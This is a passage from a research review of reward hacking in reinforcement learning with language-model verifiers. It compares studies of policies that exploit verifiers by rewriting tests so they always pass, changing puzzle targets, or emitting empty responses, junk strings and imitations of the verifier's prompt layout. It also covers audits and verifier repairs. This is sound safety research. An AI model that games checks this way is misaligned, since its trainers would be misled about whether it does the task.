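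Lyu and colleagues also kept the two different prompts from the earlier study, so their comparison still can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the prompt.

### Exploits that arrive with the fine-tuning data

Even when nobody plants fake answers in fine-tuning data, similar ones can get in. Many teams fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one before they start reinforcement learning, and the stronger model sometimes cheats.

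*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks the solution. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate program, which has no influence on training, checks whether the original puzzle was solved. Because the verifier is a program that the model can edit, the experiment provides evidence about the model's propensity to exploit a verifier, not about how language models judge answers.

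OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions. Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the editable test, as an ordinary pipeline would. About 1.2% of these were cheats, typically written when o4-mini had failed to find a real solution.

Without fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on the o4-mini solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to cheat before, reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Their rates were near zero when reinforcement learning began, so a quick check at that point would have found little wrong. When the researchers removed the cheats from the data and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, so fine-tuning in general is unlikely to be the cause.

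Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. A further experiment used 2,000 examples each time, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Larger shares led to earlier cheating, and Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with all three. At 5% there were 100 cheats, fewer than the roughly 187 in the original data, so the share of cheats seems to matter more than their number.

The data also influenced which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered cheating by itself, always changed the target. We would expect this from exposure, because both tricks earn the full reward and a model starts out more likely to try the more familiar one.

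Lyu and colleagues also found more exploitation at higher doses, though their evidence is weaker. Their core runs included 112 combinations of run and family at each dose. The policy exploited none of these at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, a trend that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

Natural propensity to hack also seems to depend on the model family. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research organisation EleutherAI reports having more trouble than it expected getting models to hack through reinforcement learning alone. It suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily carry a hack from one programming problem to another, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS models do so easily after fine-tuning.

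### Auditing before training

An auditor has to measure two things to estimate exposure, and most existing audits cover only the verifier. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, a technique from software testing. A program generates many faulty answers, submits each to a lenient verifier and a strict one, and saves those that only the lenient one accepts. The verifiers are programs that check arithmetic, tool calls and code, and Ray deliberately added realistic bugs to them.

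The buggy arithmetic checker, which took the first number anywhere in the response, accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero. Such tests show which repair is worth making first, but their results depend on what the auditor counts as wrong. For example, Math-Verify accepted all ten responses that gave the right value in ordinary prose without marking it as final, which many trainers would want.

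Ray also found that blind guessing produced an exploit of the arithmetic checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, but the guesses came from a fixed pool of templates that contained many exploits. The policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiment wrote a known exploit about once in 9,000 responses. A fuzzer can show that a flaw exists, but researchers need samples from the policy itself to judge whether training is likely to reach it soon.

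Audits of programming tasks have the same gap. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirms each exploit by running it, which is more reliable than asking a language model whether the exploit would work. But it makes no claim about what happens in training.

Sampling the policy is simple, but detecting rare patterns takes many responses. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 responses, its propensity is probably below 0.075%. At 256 responses per step, that limits the exposure to a reassuring 0.19, but at the 8,192 responses per step that Huang and colleagues used, the exposure could be as high as about 6.

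It is also unclear what an exposure of 6 would mean at that scale. Every run by Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step, so the results don't show whether onset depends on the number of rewarded exploits or on their share of the batch. The growth equation for a rare exploit depends on the share, because a larger batch doesn't make a larger update. If the equation is right, exposure still ranks the patterns within a run, but the threshold of 1.92 and the timing formula don't transfer to larger batches.

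The timing may not always follow one over exposure either. In another experiment, Prime Intellect had its model write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded the use of a single word. A word that began in 7.8% of stories reached half of them in 11 steps, and one that began in 0.31% took 45. The starting rate was 25 times lower but the wait was only four times longer, which is closer to ordinary exponential growth. If exploits spread the same way, one that seems rare enough to be safe under Lyu and colleagues' formula could arrive much sooner than expected. "Tuesday" went from 0.16% of stories to 48% by step 100.

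EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tests a way to estimate how likely a model is to produce rare exploits without sampling enormous numbers of responses. The method starts the model's reasoning with a few words taken from a copy trained to exploit, counts how often an exploit follows, and corrects for how unlikely the model was to begin with those words itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. Most of the early exploits contained no reasoning about cheating, so openings that steered the model towards deliberate cheating missed the way exploits usually arose.

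The trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful, and perfectly separated the exploits that later became common from those that didn't. However, EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and the test mostly involved distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models that weren't.

If a team already knows the exploit and can detect it, it can also predict when hacking will become common. *SimHack* fits a simple simulation to a few small training runs. For each problem, the simulation tracks the chances of a correct response, a hack and anything else, and it estimates how rewards on one problem change behaviour on others. Fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, it predicted when hacks would make up half of a 4-billion-parameter model's responses under eight new training recipes, with a typical error of 11.3%. Estimates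 from five real runs of each recipe had an error of 23.5%, because onset varies so much between identical runs. The simulation also helped choose four problem orders that delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary ones. All of these results came from programming tasks with deliberate loopholes, and the runs used to fit the simulation had to include the hacking that a trainer wants to avoid.

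In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether occasional checks by a stronger verifier would suppress hacking. Their score uses a fixed sample from the start of the run to estimate how much advantage the hacks would keep after those checks. The predictions were correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 with predictions registered beforehand. This supports the idea that whether an exploit grows is determined by its expected advantage and not just by how often it passes.

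The hardest problem for any such audit is finding a pattern that isn't on its list. Lyu and colleagues knew all 14 families in advance because they had planted them, and each fake answer appeared without any real work around it. Integer answers also made the fakes easy to count. A policy that writes longer answers can mix an exploit with a genuine attempt, as in Su's run, where invented "Key context" sections appeared beside ordinary text. Lyu and colleagues also used only one policy, a small one, and a larger one might find strings that nobody has thought to test. An auditor can look for unlisted patterns by reading responses that the verifier accepts and a trusted scorer rejects, but this reveals only patterns that the starting policy already writes often enough to appear in the sample.

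## Training with repaired or replaced verifiers

Measuring exposure can show which flaw a policy is likely to exploit first, but showing whether fixing the flaw helps requires a new training run. Few studies have reported such runs. Froger and colleagues found no further exploitation after adding a style check to the Gaia2 verifier, but published no training curves. The best evidence comes from *AdvJudge-Zero*, in which Li and colleagues repeated the same training ten times with an ordinary verifier and ten times with a repaired one.

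### Ten runs with each verifier

The ordinary verifier was Qwen3-30B, which read the question, the reference answer and the response, then answered yes or no. To repair it, Li and colleagues first used a program to search for short, natural-looking junk strings that language models wrongly accept as answers. They then fine-tuned the verifier on 10,000 labelled examples. Half were correct answers, mostly introduced by a casual phrase such as "So we get". The other half were wrong answers, split roughly equally among junk strings alone, answers to other problems, and junk strings inside ordinary sentences.

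The repair worked well in static tests, though some weaknesses remained. With strings found on other families of models, the verifier accepted at least one string on 0.4% of problems, down from 98.3%, and it still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. With 3,954 new strings, it accepted at least one on 10.3% of problems.

The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Each run lasted 500 GRPO steps on a set of 500 problems. Each step used four responses to each of four problems, for 8,000 responses per run. Li and colleagues counted a false positive whenever the verifier accepted a response that contained neither the reference answer nor a number equal to it. They classed a run as collapsed if it reached 200 false positives.

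| | MATH, original verifier | MATH, repaired | GSM8K, original verifier | GSM8K, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with 200 or more false positives | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Accepted responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| All responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |
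| Runs that ended with responses under 30 words | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The repair clearly reduced false positives. The difference between the two sets of runs is very unlikely to be due to chance on either dataset (*p* = 0.0002 on MATH and 0.0006 on GSM8K). The evidence that it reduced collapses is weaker. All three collapses among the 20 GSM8K runs were in the original group, but this would happen by chance about one time in ten if the repair had no effect.

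The averages also exaggerate the typical benefit. One GSM8K run produced 5,629 false positives, while the other nine averaged 114. The threshold of 200 false positives is 2.5% of a run's responses, so a run can cross it while the policy is still mostly trying to solve problems. The other two GSM8K runs above the threshold had 236 and 275 false positives, and their policies were still writing 34 to 40 words per response when the runs ended.

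### Policies that stopped writing

In the 20 runs with the original verifier, 11,594 false positives (88%) were empty responses, compared with 74 in the 20 runs with the repaired verifier. The other false positives included more than 200 variants of "You are a helpful assistant" on GSM8K.

In one MATH run that Li and colleagues describe, the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps. Its responses then shortened rapidly and were empty by step 170. The verifier accepted only 200 empty or nearly empty responses in the whole run. If the policy wrote nothing for the remaining 330 steps, it produced about 5,300 empty responses, and the verifier accepted about 4% of them.

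Rewards for empty responses could have started this policy's decline, but they may not fully explain why it stopped producing text. A policy can also get stuck producing empty responses without being rewarded for them, because a group of empty responses produces no update if the verifier accepts or rejects them all.

The runs with the repaired verifier also suggest that something besides false positives was going wrong. Two policies trained on MATH and one trained on GSM8K still ended up writing very short responses. The GSM8K policy was writing nothing by the end, although its run had only 68 false positives. Each update used just 16 responses, and the learning rate was 0.0005, several hundred times higher than in the larger studies. Higher rates are normal when training changes only a small set of added weights, as it did here, but combining this rate with such small batches may still have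 made training unstable.

The comparison is therefore evidence that the repair prevents false rewards. It is weaker evidence that the repair keeps a policy working, because the number of runs with very short responses fell from five to two on MATH and didn't change on GSM8K.

It is also unclear which part of the repair mattered, because the fine-tuning data included ordinary wrong answers as well as junk, and the experiment had no verifier fine-tuned on the ordinary wrong ones alone.

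### A larger policy and a verifier that didn't need repair

With a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original verifier, three runs on MATH had 96, 164 and 191 false positives. On average, 85% of the accepted responses were correct. Li and colleagues conclude that the stronger policy exploits the verifier less because it solves more problems.

The three runs averaged 150 false positives, close to the small policy's median of 168. Unlike the small policy, they produced no extreme counts, and none reached 200. With only three runs, that could easily be luck. If half of all such runs would reach 200, all three would stay below it one time in eight.

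Li and colleagues also tried to compare two ways of repairing Omni-Judge, one of the specialised verifiers from the static tests. The comparison failed because training didn't collapse even with the unrepaired Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge is highly vulnerable to strings that imitate the hidden formatting of a chat, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy never produced them. Omni-Judge also rejected the policy's empty and garbled responses.

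### Teaching a verifier to reject opening lines

Zhao and colleagues tried a simpler repair after their policy collapsed into writing "Thought Process:". They sampled 20,000 questions from Multi-sub RM's 160,000 training examples, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical fragment is a statement that we need to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all of these fragments wrong, added them to the original 160,000 examples, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the result.

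The table shows how often each verifier accepted the ten short strings from the static test. None of the strings appeared in the added training data.

| Verifier | Average | Worst string and collection | Agreement with humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no verifier training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, 160,000 answers) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B (the same plus 20,000 fragments) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
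| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

The two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter verifiers share a starting model and most of their training data, so the differences between their results mainly reflect the effect of training on the fragments. This training removed most of the remaining false positives, especially on NaturalReasoning, a collection of open-ended questions, where the average false-positive rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. But most of the improvement over the model before fine-tuning came from training on ordinary labelled answers. This suggests that the ordinary examples in the repair by Li and colleagues may have mattered too.

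The fragments did little harm to accuracy on real answers. On VerifyBench, a test of verifiers that compare responses with reference answers, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5%. On the harder version, it rose from 82.5% to 84.4%.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against either repaired verifier, so they never tested whether the repair would have prevented the collapse in their experiments. When Li and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter repaired verifier with their much larger set of strings, it still accepted at least one string on 9.6% of MATH problems. But when they attached the strings to realistic wrong answers, the verifier rejected every one. It is unclear which test better represents what a policy would find during training.

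### Adding true labels during training

Both of these repairs depend on guessing in advance what a policy will write. Moya and colleagues propose auditing the responses that the verifier accepts during training. An *audit* obtains a response's true label, for example from a human expert. According to their impossibility results, no training record can supply this outside information.

Moya and colleagues use audits to add a separate correction to each update, though it would be simpler to cancel the reward of an accepted error. Let *h* be the probability of an accepted error, and let **g** be the direction in which ordinary training moves the policy's parameters to raise the reward. They use the audited errors to estimate ∇*h*, the direction that increases *h* fastest, so moving the parameters the opposite way should reduce accepted errors.

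However, correct responses and accepted errors often have similar wording, and a correction against the errors can make correct responses less likely too. To prevent this, Moya and colleagues remove the part of ∇*h* that points along **g**. If **v** is what remains, the parameters move in the direction

**g** − *λ***v**

where *λ* sets the strength of the correction. Because **v** is at right angles to **g**, the correction doesn't change how fast the overall acceptance rate is rising at that moment. It changes only the mix of accepted responses, so any probability that it takes from errors goes to correct responses. Suppose the acceptance rate is rising by one percentage point per step while the corrected update lowers accepted errors by two. Correct responses must then rise by three.

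Accepted errors fall if

*λ*‖**v**‖² > ∇*h*·**g**

The right side is the rate at which ordinary training would increase errors, and the left side is the rate at which the correction reduces them. Moya and colleagues also limit the share of errors among accepted responses, *q*, over a longer stretch of training:

*q*(*t*) ≤ *q*(0)*e*^(−*λκt*) + (*D* / 4*λκ*)(1 − *e*^(−*λκt*))

*D* is the greatest pressure towards errors during that stretch, and *κ* measures how effective the correction remains. The effect of the initial errors fades exponentially, and the limit approaches *D*/(4*λκ*). Doubling *λ* halves this value if *D* and *κ* stay the same.

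The guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces, but auditing a random sample can also work. If each accepted response has a one-in-four chance of an audit, each error found counts four times. The estimate is right on average but noisier, so an individual update can still increase errors. The audits also have to continue, because a correction that works early in training may stop working as the policy changes.

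In a small simulated task, this correction reduced errors and increased correct responses. Without the projection, it initially reduced both errors and correct responses. With gradient regularisation, which uses only the verifier's reward, errors increased.

In the language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier was a program that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but was wrong before them, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected responses. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with five random seeds.

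Ordinary GRPO raised the acceptance rate on test prompts to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

This is a large effect, but the conditions were favourable. The exploit was common from the start and always took the same form, and the audit labels were exact. A policy might instead switch between many rare exploits, and the audits would have to find each one. The correction also depends on accurate labels. Su's run showed that a policy can learn to fool GPT-4o, so using GPT-4o as the auditor could leave some errors uncorrected.

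Auditing could also require many labels. If a verifier accepted half of the 8,192 responses in one of Huang and colleagues' batches, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would take about 1,000 labels. The experiment didn't test rates below a quarter, so it is unknown whether a much smaller sample would be enough.

### Updating the verifier alongside the policy

A trainer can keep retraining the verifier instead of correcting the policy. MiniMax did this when responses grew longer without getting better. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the verifier at every training step.

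Hong and colleagues' verifier, VerifyRM, is a discriminative model that takes the question, the reference answer and the whole response as input and outputs a score between 0 and 1. They collected 65,000 responses from 11 language models and labeled each one with both Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B. They then trained VerifyRM on the 58,700 responses for which the two labels agreed.

Each step of Cooper updates the policy and then VerifyRM. In the first stage, the policy writes several responses to each problem, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. The second stage trains VerifyRM on one correct and one wrong response per problem. The correct response is one the policy wrote and the rule-based verifier accepted. Another language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer, and the rule-based verifier confirms that the new answer is wrong. The update then raises VerifyRM's score for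 the correct response relative to its score for the wrong one.

Cooper uses rule-based checks only to select examples of correct responses, because the checks rarely accept a wrong answer. VerifyRM assigns the reward. In a preliminary test of the rule-based checker Math-Verify, 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct, but it failed to accept 204 of the 549 correct responses.

Hong and colleagues report that Cooper reduces reward hacking and outperforms training with either rules or a fixed VerifyRM. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the gain in average accuracy was 0.54%, which is too small to show on its own that updating the verifier makes it robust.

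VerifyRM is never trained directly to reject exploits that the policy discovers, because every wrong example is a rewritten version of a correct solution. If the policy finds that VerifyRM accepts a lone brace, for instance, that brace never becomes a training example. Constant updates might disrupt the exploit anyway.

Cooper also skips the verifier update for any problem on which the rules accept none of the policy's responses. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation most likely on these hard problems. If a policy collapsed completely, the rules would accept nothing, and VerifyRM would receive no updates when they were most needed. Adding the policy's wrong responses that VerifyRM had accepted to the training data would address this, but someone would first have to identify them, which again requires audits or a trusted scorer.

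### Why general-verifier held in one study and failed in another

Replacing a verifier can be as risky as keeping the original. Li and colleagues replaced Qwen3-30B with general-verifier, and all five runs collapsed. About half of the 8,000 responses in each run were false positives. Yet Huang and colleagues had used general-verifier in hybrid verifiers on three datasets without any sign of exploitation.

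Static tests of general-verifier had given conflicting results. None of the strings from Li and colleagues' search fooled it on any MATH problem, which made it the safest verifier in that test. But when Li and colleagues tried ten answers that imitated the layout of its own prompt, it accepted at least one of them on 32% of MATH problems. Zhao and colleagues had also found serious weaknesses in general-verifier with their ten-string test.

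The new runs failed because general-verifier accepted solutions in which the policy stopped before reaching an answer. While checking such a solution, the verifier wrote an answer into its own reasoning and then treated it as the policy's. R1-Distill-Verifier had made a similar mistake when it turned a lone brace into a set containing 0.3.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

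| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-7B, base version | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
| What general-verifier checks | Answer extracted from the response | The response itself, including unfinished solutions |
| Rule-based stage | Math-Verify first | None |
| Responses per update or batch | 8,192 | 16 |
| Runs | One on each of three datasets | Five |
| Outcome | Rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's | All five collapsed |

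Answer extraction is the most likely cause. Ma and colleagues built general-verifier to compare a short extracted answer with the reference, but an unfinished solution may contain enough correct work for the verifier to complete the calculation. If a program first searches for a boxed answer, the verifier never receives that work.

Extraction alone may not be enough, though, because general-verifier accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' static test. If Huang and colleagues' policy had often left out the boxed answer and their program had passed an empty string to general-verifier, the verifier would probably have rewarded many of those responses. Their rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's, so either responses without a boxed answer were rare or the program rejected them before they reached the verifier.

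Unfinished solutions may have been rare because Huang and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response, which is enough for most solutions by an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model. A shorter limit would cut off more solutions and give the policy more chances to be rewarded for unfinished work. The policy could then learn to stop early or to ramble until it reached the limit.

A small policy probably makes the problem worse. A 0.5-billion-parameter model solves fewer problems, so an accepted unfinished solution is compared with fewer correct ones and earns a larger advantage. The larger policy avoided the extreme false-positive counts with Qwen3-30B as the verifier, but Li and colleagues didn't train it against general-verifier, so its size may not be the reason.

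The rule-based stage is a less likely explanation, because a hybrid verifier still sends solutions without an answer to the language model. The rules could help indirectly by rewarding correct solutions more consistently, which would reduce the exploit's relative advantage. This effect is probably small, because general-verifier already recognises most correct answers.

Lyu and colleagues also trained against general-verifier without a rule-based stage. They found no exploitation in one of those runs, despite its high exposure, but they counted only 14 known kinds of fake answer, which didn't include unfinished solutions.

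The studies differ in too many ways to answer the question. Repeating the five collapsed runs while passing only extracted answers to the verifier, and rejecting any response that lacked one, would test the most likely explanation using few resources. Raising the length limit in a separate set of runs would show how much truncation contributed.

### Which verifiers collapsed and which held

The table lists training runs in which a fixed language model helped check responses against a known answer. The studies define failure differently, so the last column describes what happened in each run. "After rules" means the model checked only answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected.

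| Study | Verifier | Policy | Data | Algorithm | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | WebInstructSub | REINFORCE | 1 | Collapsed into opening lines |
| Su | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | GRPO | 1 | Exploited after about 400 steps |
| Su | GPT-4o | Four base models | HotpotQA, alone or mixed with other data | GRPO | 11 | No exploitation seen |
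| Huang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Verifier, after rules | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR, Skywork-OR1, WebInstruct-Verified | GRPO | 1 on each | Training reward left GPT-4o's in all 3 |
| Huang and colleagues | general-verifier, after rules | Qwen2.5-7B | The same three datasets | GRPO | 1 on each | Held in all 3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Untuned DeepSeek 1.5B model, after rules | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR | GRPO | 1 | Held |
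| Huang and colleagues | xVerify-3B-Ia, after rules | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR | GRPO | 1 | Held |
| Lyu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Verifier | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with planted fakes | Hard mathematics problems | GRPO | 3 | Exploited in 3 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Untuned DeepSeek 1.5B model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with planted fakes | Hard mathematics problems | GRPO | 3 | Exploited in 1 |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Claude Haiku, followed by exact scoring | Qwen3, 4B | Access decisions | Group-relative | 1 | Held |
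| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | GRPO | 10 | 5 reached 200 false positives |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | GRPO | 10 | 3 reached 200 false positives |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, repaired | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | GRPO | 10 | None reached 200; 2 ended with very short responses |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, repaired | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | GSM8K | GRPO | 10 | None reached 200; 1 ended with empty responses |
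| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | GRPO | 3 | None reached 200 |
| Li and colleagues | general-verifier | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | MATH | GRPO | 5 | Collapsed in all 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Omni-Judge | 0.5B model | Mathematics | GRPO | Not stated | Held |
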